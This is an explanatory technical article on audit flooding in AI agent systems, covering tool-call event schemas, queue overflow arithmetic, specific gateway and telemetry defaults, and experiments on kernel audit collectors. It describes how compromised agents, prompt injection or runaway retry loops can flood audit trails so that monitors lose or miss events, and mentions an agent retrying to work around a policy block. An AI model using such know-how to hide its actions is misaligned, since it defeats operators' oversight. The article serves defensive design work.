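# Audit flooding in AI agent systems: how excess tool-call records exhaust storage, hide security signals and cause lost events

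## What a tool call leaves in the audit trail, and who can flood it

Audit flooding occurs when audit records are produced, intentionally or not, faster than a system can store, process or read them. In AI agent systems, these records come from tool calls. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task, choosing each step itself. A tool call is the structured request through which the agent acts on outside systems, for example to read a customer record or send a payment. An operator can place a gateway between the agent and those systems. Every tool call passes through this server-side component, which authorizes the call, limits how many calls the agent may make, and records each decision as an audit event. Investigators rely on the resulting audit trail when something has gone wrong, so an attacker may want to damage it, but a badly written retry loop can do the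 same damage.

### One deletion, from request to event

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a gateway in enough detail to trace a single call. One of its example tools, `transaction.hard_delete`, permanently deletes a transaction. Suppose an agent requests an immediate deletion. The gateway checks the credential and looks up the application account behind it. It then checks the network address, the rate limit, the scopes (permissions an operator has granted the account), any finer policy rules, and whether the transaction is within the right customer's data. The first check that fails determines the reason code in the reply.

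Even if the deletion request passes every check, OpenPort does not execute it immediately by default. It saves write requests as drafts, which wait until a human operator approves or rejects them. Requests run immediately only if an operator has enabled this for a limited period. Nobody has done so here, so the gateway stores a draft and emits an event like this one. The field names and codes follow the specification, but the identifiers, time and address are fictitious.

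```json
{
  "id": "aud_58213",
  "created_at": "2026-10-07T09:14:03Z",
  "app_id": "app_ledger_bot",
  "key_id": "key_04",
  "actor_user_id": "svc_bookkeeping",
  "performed_by_user_id": null,
  "action": "agent.action.draft.created",
  "draft_id": "drf_2290",
  "execution_id": null,
  "request_id": "req_7731",
  "status": "denied",
  "code": "agent.auto_execute_disabled",
  "ip": "198.51.100.20",
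  "user_agent": "invoice-agent/2.3",
  "details": { "actionType": "transaction.hard_delete", "risk": "high" }
}
```

The `app_id` field identifies the account, `key_id` identifies the credential, and `actor_user_id` identifies the user whose authority the agent acts under. `performed_by_user_id` is empty until an operator approves the draft, and `execution_id` is empty until the deletion runs. The status "denied" refers to the agent's request for immediate execution, since the draft was created. Without line breaks and spacing, the event takes up about 440 bytes.

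In Zhu and colleagues' design, one approved deletion can easily leave four events, because the preflight (an optional estimate of the action's impact), the creation of the draft, the operator's approval and the execution each have their own event name. The design also requires auditing for authenticated requests in general and lets waiting agents poll a draft's status. An agent that polls repeatedly can therefore add any number of events without attempting anything new.

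The example also does not identify the transaction that the agent tried to delete, because OpenPort's minimum schema has no dedicated field for the object of an action. The transaction can be looked up through `draft_id`, but only while the draft exists. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of security properties in agent runtimes, is stricter and requires the record of an authorization decision to identify the subject, operation, resource, decision and reason. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) is more detailed still and links the call to the user's session, the agent's plan, the capability token and the version of the policy that allowed it. Such entries are better evidence, but they are larger, so fewer calls fill a disk.

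### From the event to its reader

In a typical deployment, the gateway places each event in a queue, which absorbs bursts, and another process moves events from the queue to the sink. The sink stores or forwards the events, and can be a database, write-once storage, or a security monitoring product that collects records from many systems. Zhu and colleagues recommend a durable, append-only sink but leave the internal logging system to the implementer. Their reference implementation keeps audit events in memory. For v0.1.0, the version they evaluated, they list tests of audit completeness as future work. OpenPort is therefore a good guide to what an event should contain, but it provides no evidence about how many events reach the sink.

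Concurrent tool calls can race to append audit entries. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents on a local machine, includes this race in its threat model. It requires accepted records to form one ordered chain and forbids the system from silently authorizing an action if the audit record is not saved.

Both people and programs read the audit trail. In one case, intruders using automated agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a detection pipeline that uses language models to sort security telemetry first surfaced the attack, and responders then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. At ten seconds an event, one person would have needed about 47 hours to read that log once.

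The same queues and disks often also carry operational telemetry, the timings, traces and debugging output that engineers use to keep a system running. Engineers can sample telemetry because a tenth of the timings still gives a usable average, but keeping only a tenth of the audit events would probably omit the one deletion that matters. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep richer debugging detail in operational logs, separate from the audit sink and under different access controls.

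A record's origin does not determine whether it is evidence. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes telemetry from the gateway, the endpoint and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. Gateway telemetry shows what action an agent attempted and with what authority, endpoint telemetry describes the state of the machine, and harness telemetry can help explain the purpose of a call. The minimum records it lists include the person who started the task, the agent, the tool action and its destination, approvals, enforcement decisions and the material effect. If only the harness records an approval, the harness trace is evidence and operators should not sample it.

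### What an investigator has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what the trail is for. They start from a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it should not have. An investigator then has to find out what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that a defensible answer needs five things from the record:

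- the action itself, with enough fields to reconstruct it;
- the context of the action, including retries, fallbacks and approvals;
- enough information to decide mechanically whether the action broke a stated rule;
- the chain of responsibility from user to agent to tool;
- protection of the record against later alteration.

The requirement for context bears most directly on flooding. In a variant of the email case, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent retries with altered content, and a human approves the second attempt. The final email looks ordinary on its own, but a record of the blocked attempt lets an investigator ask whether the agent was working around the policy. A flood multiplies denials and retries, so a system that discards "repetitive" denials to save space may discard the context of the action that finally succeeded.

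Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can tell from the trail whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events the trail holds. They acknowledge that their measure of context cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but went unrecorded. An investigator faces the same problem after silent loss, in which an event disappears without any trace that something is missing.

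The paper's static scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 64 percent of which concern tool functions that accept unvalidated input from the model. The paper presents these as security findings, and they do not measure how many audit events any system loses. A component that checked and signed a record of each tool call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. Careful recording therefore looks practical in normal operation, but its behaviour under a flood is untested. The paper also covers reconstruction after the logs are gone, using statistical signals planted in the agents' text. With all agent identifiers removed, that method reached only 21.5 to 24.5 percent attribution at the level of individual agents, against at most 4.2 percent for the baselines. It cannot check policies or repair a damaged record, so it is a poor substitute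 for stored events.

### Where volume breaks the path

Too many events can cause three kinds of failure. The system can discard events before storing them because the queue is full. Storage can also run out, and the system must then stop recording, overwrite existing records or stop working. The third failure, masking, happens when every event is stored intact but nobody notices the important ones. A larger disk does not reduce masking, and a better search tool cannot find events that were never stored.

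MITRE's *CWE-779*, "Logging of Excessive Data", is an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It describes how oversized logs consume disk space and processor time, and can help an attacker avoid notice because administrators cannot process them effectively. It does not discuss events lost in the queue. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as low, but the entry dates from 2009, well before tool-calling agents were producing log traffic.

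### Who can produce the volume

An attacker running a compromised agent with valid credentials has the most direct control, choosing the tools, arguments, timing and number of calls. Because the gateway must audit authenticated requests, it has to write a record for every call it accepts for processing. Under OpenPort's assumptions, this attacker cannot alter the gateway or its policy, reach the application's database directly, or read the audit stream, and every event that survives carries the key's identifier. Defenders are in a weaker position when agents report on themselves. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a draft specification for agents that report their state to a server, warns that a compromised agent could report false state, so it requires the server to record the source and credential behind every event.

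An attacker who uses prompt injection has much less control. They plant instructions in a document, web page or support ticket, which the agent reads as part of its work and may act on. They have no credentials and can't change the agent's code, so success depends on how the model responds. But the instructions don't have to make the agent do anything forbidden. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes in its threat model ordinary inputs that lead an agent to repeat tool calls, retries or polling. The audit trail would then record the flood as permitted actions by a legitimate agent.

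A retry loop is usually accidental, and no one adjusts it to evade a limit. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops without an effective stopping bound and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of the projects scanned. Unbounded retries accounted for 17 and unbounded tool-call loops for 16. The count comes from code analysis, so it doesn't measure how often the loops run out of control in practice. Not all of them would flood an audit trail. For example, an assistant published by NVIDIA asks the model again whenever it returns an empty answer. That loop costs money, but a gateway would record none of it until the model called a tool.

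Many agents working at once can overload a shared queue even if each stays within its own allowance. No single agent controls the total, and possibly nobody does if agents can start other agents. Hugging Face's disclosure of an intrusion described a swarm that carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, but did not report that the volume overwhelmed the company's logs.

Callers without valid credentials cannot get a tool to run, but they can choose how many requests to send and what to put in them. *Testing for Writing User Provided Data to Disk*, from a legacy guide by the web-security foundation OWASP, describes applications that correctly reject an overlong value and then write the whole value to the log. Without limits on entry size and total log space, logging these rejected values can fill the disk. OpenPort allows a gateway to count such requests in aggregate instead of writing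 an event for each.

### Why an agent is harder to plan for than an ordinary client

Conventional software can also flood a log, but its developers usually fix the number of retries and the pause between them in advance, so an operator can estimate the worst case. An agent's model instead chooses its next action after each failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) showed that the same feedback leads to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. In one comparison, five of the six open models repeated the call after a temporary error, which was the correct response, in at most 37 percent of cases. Agents also repeat calls when they should not. The paper cites a benchmark with deliberately broken tools in which up to 22.2 percent of trials contained three or more consecutive calls to the same tool.

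Audit volume also depends on the model. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and scored lower than GPT-5, which averaged 3.41. Switching between the two could change the audit volume of the same work by a factor of almost five.

Small changes in prompt wording can affect even recent models. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse an idempotency key, the identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, irrelevant key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called that key a "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models reused the valid key every time. When an agent drops the key, the gateway may treat the retry as a new request with its own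 draft and events, and a program that merges duplicates can no longer match it to the original. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reduced duplicate effects in a simulator by checking the outside system's state before allowing a retry, though that check also leaves a record if it passes through the gateway.

Parallel work also makes planning harder. An operator can count the servers that run a conventional client, but can't count agents in advance in the same way, because an agent may delegate to others during a task. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 loops, 14 of which were conversations among several agents with no limit on turns. OpenAI lists "runaway or cascading execution" among the failures to test for and calls for enforceable limits on both delegation and execution.

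Finally, agents write much of the text that a gateway may log. In the example event, the `request_id` and `user_agent` values come from the client, and a careless implementation could copy the call's arguments into `details`. An agent can fill such fields with a paragraph or a page it has just read, whereas a conventional client fills them from a template. Zhu and colleagues want `details` kept small and free of full payloads, and *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* recommends a cap of 16 kilobytes per event. An event at that cap would still be about 37 times the size of the example, so limiting the number of calls does not by itself determine how many bytes are logged.

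## How a full queue loses events

A background worker moves events from the gateway's queue to the sink, usually in batches. If events keep arriving faster than the worker can send them, the queue fills, and the system must discard events or make the gateway wait. Three quantities determine when the queue fills and how many events the system loses: the arrival rate *a*, the drain rate *d* (events the worker removes per second) and the capacity *B* (events the queue can hold).

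### How quickly the queue fills

If *a* events arrive each second and the worker can remove *d*, a steady stream never fills the queue as long as *a* is no greater than *d*. When *a* is greater, the backlog grows by *a* − *d* events each second, so an empty queue with room for *B* events fills after *B*/(*a* − *d*) seconds. Once it is full, the worker makes room for only *d* of the *a* events that arrive each second. The system loses the other *a* − *d*, or a fraction 1 − *d*/*a* of arrivals.

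The last expression does not include capacity, so capacity has no effect on the share of events lost in a flood that never ends. In a flood of *T* seconds, *aT* events arrive, the worker removes *dT*, and up to *B* are still in the queue at the end. The loss is therefore (*a* − *d*)*T* − *B* events, or none if that is negative. A larger queue saves a fixed number of events, however long the flood lasts.

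Suppose 5,000 events arrive each second and the worker removes 1,000. A queue of 1,024 events and one a hundred times larger then lose the following shares:

| Length of flood | Queue of 1,024 | Queue of 102,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 78.0% | none |
| 1 minute | 79.7% | 45.9% |
| 10 minutes | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| 1 hour | 80.0% | 79.4% |

The queue would need room for 14.4 million events to lose none in an hour. That is about 6.3 gigabytes if each event were as large as the 440-byte example. Long queues also delay alerts, since a worker handling 1,000 events a second needs 102 seconds to empty the larger queue. If the queue is in memory, a crash destroys everything in it.

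Larger queues help absorb bursts. If 5,000 events arrive in one second and none in the next nine, the average is 500 a second, half of what the worker can handle. A queue that holds 1,024 events still loses 2,976 of the 5,000, which an operator who compares only average rates would miss. A queue that holds 4,000 loses none.

### Which events survive

During a long flood, any policy that discards events loses the same share of them, but which events are lost depends on the policy. Open Agent Loops' *OverflowPolicy*, part of the documentation for an agent-building library, defines three common choices: "drop-oldest", "drop-newest" and "block".

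Drop-oldest removes the event at the head of the queue and admits the new one. An event is lost if *B* later events arrive before the worker reaches it. With room for 1,024 events and 5,000 arrivals a second, that takes about 0.2 seconds. A flood can therefore push out an important event that came before it if the worker is slow or stalled at that moment. Events at the end of a flood survive because nothing arrives to displace them. Open Agent Loops recommends drop-oldest for live input on the ground that losing stale context does the least harm. In an audit trail, however, the oldest event may be the denial or approval needed to understand the events after it.

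Drop-newest discards the new event and leaves the queue unchanged, so a later flood cannot displace an event that is already waiting. An event is at risk if the flood starts before it arrives. Once the queue is full, each new event has only a *d*/*a* chance of entering it, or 20 percent at the rates above. The trail would then contain the start of the flood but probably not the deletion that happened in the middle of it.

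Batching makes these losses come in blocks. If 5,000 events arrive each second and the worker removes a batch of 100 every tenth of a second, either policy repeatedly keeps about 100 consecutive events and then loses about 400. An approval and an execution a few milliseconds apart will usually be kept or lost together, so investigators can't rely on neighbouring events to fill in for a lost one.

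Random sampling keeps each event with a fixed probability, so an attacker gains no advantage from timing, but cutting 5,000 events to 1,000 still means discarding four in five. An approved OpenPort deletion produces four events. If the system keeps each one independently with a one-in-five chance, all four survive in 0.16 percent of cases and none survives in 41 percent. Sampling at a fixed rate also discards events on quiet days, when the queue has room for them.

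Blocking makes the gateway wait until the queue has room. The full queue then loses no events, but tool calls slow to the worker's pace, including those from agents that didn't cause the flood. If the sink stops completely, tool calls stop too. Events can still be lost before they enter the queue. In Open Agent Loops' definition, the caller still owns an item that the buffer has refused, so a caller that stops waiting can lose the event.

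None of these policies depends on what an event records, so a revocation competes for space with routine status polling unless it has its own queue.

### The queue in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents the toolkit as open-source runtime security for AI agents. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* sets default limits of 1,024 events in the toolkit's event queue and 100 events per export batch. When the queue is full, the software must drop the oldest event, count the drop and never block the caller.

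If this queue drains at 1,000 events a second and a flood adds 5,000 a second, it fills in 1,024/4,000 seconds, or about 0.26 seconds, and then loses 80 percent of events. The drain rate is an assumption, and the toolkit's documents are compatible with very different values. The specification requires the worker to wake every two seconds, or sooner if 100 events are waiting. If it wakes promptly, the drain rate depends on how fast the sink accepts a batch, and 1,000 events a second means a tenth of a second per batch of 100. The specification also requires the event processor to handle at least 10,000 events a second, and at that rate a flood of 5,000 would cause no loss. But Microsoft's *ADR-0020*, a record of a design decision, equates five batches with ten seconds at the default schedule. That implies one batch every two seconds, or 50 events a second, and the queue would then lose 99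 percent of events in the same flood.

The specification reports no load test to show which figure is realistic. Even at the required 10,000 events a second, the default queue holds only a tenth of a second of traffic, so a brief pause in the worker would overflow it. Slow exports also make drop-oldest easier to exploit. An export call can take up to ten seconds to time out, and during a call that long, a little more than 100 new events a second would push out an event that was waiting when the call began.

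Microsoft's *ADR-0019* allows such losses because the queue forwards events to outside systems, such as security monitors and message buses, while a separate audit log remains "the source of truth". If that log is intact, investigators can recover an event that the queue dropped, but the security monitor will have missed it when it happened.

This defence is reasonable, but the specification weakens it in two places. First, it lists the drop-oldest queue as a mitigation for audit flooding, although a bounded queue protects only the gateway's memory and can still lose events. Second, the function that writes an audit log entry returns nothing and must not raise an exception, so a gateway that relies on it cannot tell when a write has failed and therefore cannot fail closed. The specification nevertheless claims that no action can be authorized without audit capture. With this interface, a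 gateway can establish only that it tried to write the entry.

Another component of the toolkit, the event bus, keeps up to 100,000 events in memory and evicts the oldest when full. At ten events a second, that history covers almost three hours, but a flood of 5,000 a second replaces all of it in 20 seconds.

Microsoft's *Releases* lists the specification and the event-sink interface under version 3.6.0, from May 2026. The notes up to version 4.1.0, from 9 June, mention no change to the queue or circuit breaker. Operators can configure the queue size, batch size and delays, so a deployment may behave quite differently from one that uses the defaults.

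### When the circuit breaker stops exports

A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service so that the caller does not wait for each one to time out. In Microsoft's specification, five consecutive export failures open the breaker. The worker then skips exports for 60 seconds before trying again. If that attempt fails, it skips exports for another 60 seconds. The specification does not make clear what happens to events during these pauses.

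Events may wait in the queue for a minute until the next attempt. Nothing drains during that time, so an initially empty queue of 1,024 events overflows if more than about 17 arrive each second. A hundred agents that each produce one event every five seconds already exceed that rate. If the next attempt also fails, the limit falls to about 8.5 a second. At 5,000 events a second, the queue fills in a fifth of a second and has discarded 298,976 of 300,000 events by the end of the minute. It drops the oldest events first, so the 1,024 that remain come from the last fifth of a second.

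However, the specification also defines a "dropped" result for events that a sink discards on purpose, such as when its breaker is open. On this reading, the worker keeps taking batches from the queue and marks them as dropped. The queue need not fill, but the affected sink receives none of that minute's events, however low the arrival rate. Microsoft's design record for the breaker favours this reading, since every sink has its own breaker and healthy sinks continue to receive events, which would be difficult if events had to wait in a shared queue for the failing sink.

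The choice matters most at ordinary load. At ten events a second, waiting preserves all 600 events from the minute, while discarding loses all 600 for that sink. In a flood of 5,000 a second, waiting saves only 0.3 percent of the events. Discarding may also be harder to notice, because the specification defines its dropped-entries metric as counting drops "due to backpressure". A literal implementation could therefore omit events it discarded because the breaker was open.

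Events can also be lost before the breaker opens. The five failures that open it may take 50 seconds if each lasts until the timeout. The specification allows but does not require retries of failed batches, so an implementation that does not retry could lose up to 500 events in that time.

A flood could open the breaker by itself. The specification recommends rate limits on the toolkit's central audit collector, which must return error code 429 for excess requests. If a sink treats those replies as failed exports, five in a row would open the breaker and stop all exports to the collector for a minute. The rate limit, which is meant to reject only excess requests, would then block ordinary events too. The specification lists both the rate limit and the breaker as mitigations for audit flooding, but does not discuss how they interact.

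A circuit breaker doesn't have to discard events. The documentation for *go events*, a programming library for distributing events, states that its breaker never drops them. It backs off and retries, so whatever feeds it has to hold the waiting events and can run out of space instead.

A draft proposal from May 2026, *Governance Event Sink SPI*, would treat evidence and telemetry differently within Microsoft's toolkit. Each sink would have its own queue of 10,000 events. When their queues are full, sinks for audit and security monitoring would block the producer, while sinks for observability and debugging would drop the oldest events and report the loss. Blocking is essential because the proposal would also turn the audit log into one of these sinks, removing the separate log that the designers had relied on to justify drops. Under the same flood of 5,000 events a second and drain of 1,000,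 the larger queue would fill in 2.5 seconds, and the gateway would then slow to the pace of its audit sink.

### Queues designed for telemetry

Microsoft based its queue on the batch processor in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose libraries export traces, metrics and logs. Such processors mostly handle spans, which are timed records of individual operations. In OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go*, the queue holds 2,048 spans by default, with a maximum batch of 512 and a delay of five seconds between exports. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* gives the same values for Python. For log records, *batch processing* gives the same queue and batch sizes but a delay of one second.

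Overflow behaviour varies more than queue size does. The Go version drops spans when the queue is full, unless a developer turns on an option to block instead. The Rust code in *span processor with async runtime.rs* drops a new span if there is no room for it, and counts the dropped span. The documentation for a third-party plugin, *batch export*, describes a queue that drops its oldest spans. An operator who knows only that a system exports through OpenTelemetry therefore can't tell whether the beginning or the end of a flood will be kept.

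Export timing also affects how many spans are lost. The plugin's worker sends up to 512 spans each second and leaves the rest for the next round, so a flood of 5,000 a second would lose about 90 percent. Some processors have drained even more slowly because they waited for a timer when the queue was already full. *Always export batch when limit reached*, a 2021 code change, corrected this in one span processor. Before the change, the queue had to hold everything that arrived between two exports. A queue with 2,048 places and a five-second delay between exports would limit the safe rate to about 410 spans a second.

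In *BatchLogRecordProcessorBuilder doesn't force flush logs to export when the maxQueueSize is full*, the developer tongshushan (2024) reported sending more than 100 log records in one minute with a queue size of 10 and a delay of two minutes. The exporter received 8. With the default queue size, it received all of them. This is one user's bug report, with an unusually small queue and no agent involved, but the loss of more than 90 percent matches what the formulas predict when almost nothing drains before the queue fills.

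These designs suit telemetry, since a slow monitoring service should not hold up the application, but their default settings are unsuitable for audit events. The blocking option in Go prevents losses from a full queue, but the queued events are held only in memory and are lost if the process crashes. An audit event needs a durable copy, for example in a write-ahead log, before it enters such a queue.

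Wazuh, a security monitoring system, collects events through a program called an agent on each monitored machine. The agent discards new events once its buffer is full. By default, it warns operators when the buffer reaches 90 percent of capacity and sends a more serious alert when the buffer is full. If the buffer does not fall below the warning level within a set time, the agent sends another alert reporting a flood. Operators then know roughly when events may be missing, but not what those events contained.

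## Dropping events or slowing the system: what experiments found

When its queue is full, a gateway can discard audit events or make agents wait. Researchers have measured the effects of both choices in operating-system auditing, where a collector records system calls (the requests programs make to open files, start other programs and use the network). Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, overloaded several widely used collectors and built their own, NODROP, which lost no events in their tests. They did not test AI agents, so their results mostly apply to agents by analogy.

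### How one process overloads a shared collector

In the collectors that Jiang and colleagues studied, a kernel component intercepts system calls from every process and puts the resulting events in buffers. A separate program reads the buffers and stores or forwards the events. All processes share this program, which treats their events alike, regardless of each process's importance or limit on processor time.

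Jiang and colleagues call a process a "super producer" if it generates events faster than the shared collector can handle them. The process needs no administrator rights, and an attacker doesn't have to take it over. Sending many requests to a complex website can be enough to make its web server a super producer.

The operator must either limit the collector's processor time and lose events, or let it take as much as it needs and leave less for other applications. The lost events include those of other processes, so an intruder elsewhere on the machine may leave no trace. Linux control groups, which cap the resources of a group of processes, do not remove this trade-off, because the super producer can stay within its cap while the collector does the processor-intensive work outside it.

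### How many events the collectors lost

Jiang and colleagues tested eight configurations, a virtual and a physical machine with each of 1, 4, 16 and 32 processor cores. A script started one process per core, and each process alternated between writing data and counting. The researchers varied the mix of writing and counting to control how many events the script generated in 30 seconds.

On one core, the commercial tool Sysdig lost 31 percent of events on the virtual machine and 33 percent on the physical one. On 32 cores, it lost 98.5 and 98.9 percent respectively, because a single thread still processed events from every core. LTTng, a Linux tracing tool with a buffer that can grow, lost nothing on one core but lost 71.9 percent on the 32-core virtual machine and about 60 percent on the physical one. Linux Audit, Linux's built-in auditing system, lost nearly all events once the script reached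 1 percent of its top speed. NODROP lost no events in any configuration.

To find out whether a collector would miss an actual intrusion, the researchers ran two websites on a 16-core server. Twenty simulated visitors kept the first site, a social network, busy for three to five minutes. The researchers then broke into the second site and opened a connection for controlling it remotely. They repeated this 120 times per collector and setting, and counted the trials in which the collector recorded nothing about the connection:

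| Collector | Default Linux settings | Separate processor quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 120 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng | 107 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| Linux Audit | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| NODROP | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Quotas made little difference because the social network never exceeded its quota and the collectors still handled both sites' events together. The count is conservative because it excludes trials in which the collector kept even one event about the connection, even if the rest of the evidence was gone. However, the researchers broke in only after each collector was overloaded, so the near-perfect scores describe what happens during an overload and are little help in estimating how often one would occur.

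### What complete recording cost other applications

To measure how much avoiding event loss slows the system, Jiang and colleagues modified Sysdig in two ways. Sysdig-Camflow runs a processing thread on every core, an approach taken from the research system CamFlow. Sysdig-Integrity keeps Sysdig's single processing thread but pauses the running process when the event buffer is full.

The researchers then gave the social network 80 percent of the server's processor time and the second site 20 percent. Without a collector, traffic to the social network had no effect on the second site. The second site's worst performance loss was 40.1 percent with Sysdig, 55.6 percent with Sysdig-Camflow and 83.7 percent with Sysdig-Integrity.

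Without quotas, the server handled up to 34,000 packets a second with no collector running and 32,000 with Sysdig, but only 15,000 with either of the modified versions. Complete recording therefore more than halved the traffic needed to overload the server.

Dropping events does not reliably protect performance. With quotas in place, unmodified Sysdig missed the intrusion in 115 of 120 trials and could still slow the neighbouring site by 40.1 percent. On single-core machines, LTTng and Linux Audit also slowed other applications in proportion to the flood, because the collector and the applications shared the only core.

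Sysdig-Integrity performed worst even though it applies backpressure, which is meant to slow the source of the flood. Each of its buffers belongs to a processor core, so when a buffer fills, the process running on that core has to wait, even if another process filled the buffer. The draft proposal to give each audit sink in Microsoft's toolkit one blocking queue has the same weakness.

### How NODROP charges each thread for its events

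NODROP also makes programs wait, but only for their own events. It gives a separate buffer to every thread, the unit of a program to which the operating system assigns processor time. It then works as follows:

1. A thread makes a system call, and NODROP's kernel module intercepts it.
2. The kernel carries out the call.
3. The module writes an event to that thread's buffer.
4. If the buffer still has room, the thread continues.
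5. If the buffer is full or the thread is exiting, NODROP pauses the thread and starts a small piece of processing code inside it, loading the code first if necessary.
6. This code stores or forwards the events, using the thread's own allowance of processor time.
7. The code finishes and the thread resumes.

A thread that makes a million system calls has to process a million events before it can do much else, so flooding slows down the thread that causes it. The operating system's ordinary scheduler enforces this, and nobody has to choose a maximum event rate. Jiang and colleagues rejected such a cap because a suitable value is hard to find when load changes, and because an attacker could stay below it by spreading a flood over several processes. They also considered separate buffers insufficient if a shared thread still processes all the events.

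NODROP's processing code runs inside a program that may be hostile. To protect the code, NODROP loads it at a random address and gives it its own memory, using a processor feature called memory protection keys to block access by the rest of the program. NODROP also raises the code's privileges so that it can write to files even when the program is in a sandbox, and holds back signals so that the program can't interrupt it.

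Across the eight configurations, NODROP's overhead averaged 6.58 percent over Linux without auditing, and applications ran 6.30 percent faster with NODROP than with Sysdig. Results varied widely around these averages. On a single-core virtual machine, NODROP slowed the web server Nginx by 9.8 percent, while Sysdig slowed it by 55.3 percent. On a 32-core virtual machine, NODROP slowed Postmark, a benchmark that simulates a mail server, by 19.1 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for Sysdig, which could use an idle core. During a flood, the slowdown was 33.5 percent with NODROP and 6.4 percent with Sysdig. Sysdig's figure is lower partly because it discards most events in a flood on a machine of that size.

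NODROP processes a buffer only when the buffer is full or the thread exits, so a rare but important event from a quiet thread may stay in memory for a long time. Other threads cannot displace the event, but a machine crash would destroy it.

### Larger buffers and data reduction

Jiang and colleagues also tested larger buffers. They gave Sysdig and LTTng 768 megabytes per core, the largest size that did not crash the system. On the 32-core virtual machine, the share of events lost fell from 98.5 to 86.1 percent for Sysdig and from 71.9 to 49.5 percent for LTTng. Linux Audit, with a buffer of 77,000 messages, still lost more than 99 percent. The 768-megabyte buffers would take up 24 gigabytes on a 32-core machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Enlarging the buffer from 8 to 768 megabytes also reduced the rate at which programs could generate events by 35 percent. These tests were short, and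 the improvement would shrink in a longer flood.

The researchers added CPR, an algorithm that removes redundant events, to the kernel. It removed more than 70 percent of events but could handle only 2,000 a second per core. A super producer easily generates 100,000 a second, which would take one core 50 seconds to process. The modified collector paused processes whenever its buffer was full, so application performance fell almost to zero.

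This result counts against reduction methods with high overhead, but lighter ones exist. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) built a kernel filter called Nitro-R that skips an event if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within the past second. It reduced the overhead of their collector, Nitro, by a further 34 percent on average. But in an agent's audit trail, such a filter could remove retries that investigators need for context.

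### Later tests of other collectors

Sekar, Kimm and Aich confirmed in *eAudit* that collectors lose events under load. On a 12-core machine, Sysdig lost 95 percent or more of events in the worst case. In the Postmark benchmark, it lost about 60 percent, while two newer tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost about 90 percent. Sekar and colleagues put Sysdig's processing speed at roughly a million records a second. This fits the earlier results from Jiang and colleagues, who give a rate of 1.6 million events a second per core. If all 32 cores produced events at that rate, a loss of 98.5 percent would leave about 770,000 a second for Sysdig's single thread.

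The studies disagree about how many events Linux Audit loses. Jiang and colleagues found that it lost nearly all events in a flood. In Sekar and colleagues' tests it lost none, but programs took five to eight times as long to run. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested SPADE, which builds graphs of activity from Linux Audit's records, and found that it lost 91 to 99 percent of events. The most likely reason is configuration, since Linux Audit's settings determine whether it drops events or makes programs wait. SPADE may also have lost events that Linux Audit had delivered.

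*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) explains why Linux Audit is slow. Linux Audit formats each event as text of 200 to 1,024 bytes, places it in a single buffer that all cores share, and sends it through a local network interface. On the test computer, that interface could carry about 32,000 small packets a second, while the database program Memcached made more than 66,000 system calls a second on each core.

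A badly overloaded collector can lose events and slow the system at the same time, as tests of CamFlow show. Jiang and colleagues classed CamFlow among the collectors that protect completeness, but they tested their own imitation of it. When Sekar and colleagues ran the original, it lost about 66 percent of events in Postmark. Houssel and colleagues measured losses of 95 to 96 percent in two of their three workloads, and found that CamFlow slowed the network workload by 55 percent and the file workload by 45 percent.

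#### Making each event cheaper

Sekar and colleagues avoided losses by reducing the work per event. Their collector, eAudit, encodes a system call in 17 bytes on average, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for Linux Audit. It gathers events in a small cache on each core, moves them to a shared buffer about 100 at a time, and wakes the program that reads the buffer after every eighth transfer. The researchers calculate that this cuts the time spent buffering a system call from 3.7 microseconds to about 0.01. Important calls, such as those that start a program or change a user's privileges, go to the reading program immediately. No event stays in a cache longer than about 16 milliseconds, which avoids NODROP's problem with quiet threads.

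In its developers' tests, eAudit lost no events even at 17 million system calls a second. Programs took 18 percent longer on average, or 5.8 percent longer when three benchmarks designed to make as many calls as possible were excluded. Houssel and colleagues also found no losses in their three workloads. But when Zhao and colleagues ran seven benchmarks with 16 threads each, eAudit lost up to 4.9 percent of events and their own Nitro lost up to 2.2 percent. Adding cryptographic protection to eAudit raised its losses to between 10 and 52 percent.

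These collectors are therefore lossless only below a certain event rate, and extra work on each event lowers that rate. They also do not isolate producers from one another. All processes still share eAudit's main buffer and its reader, so a fast enough super producer could again make eAudit lose other processes' events.

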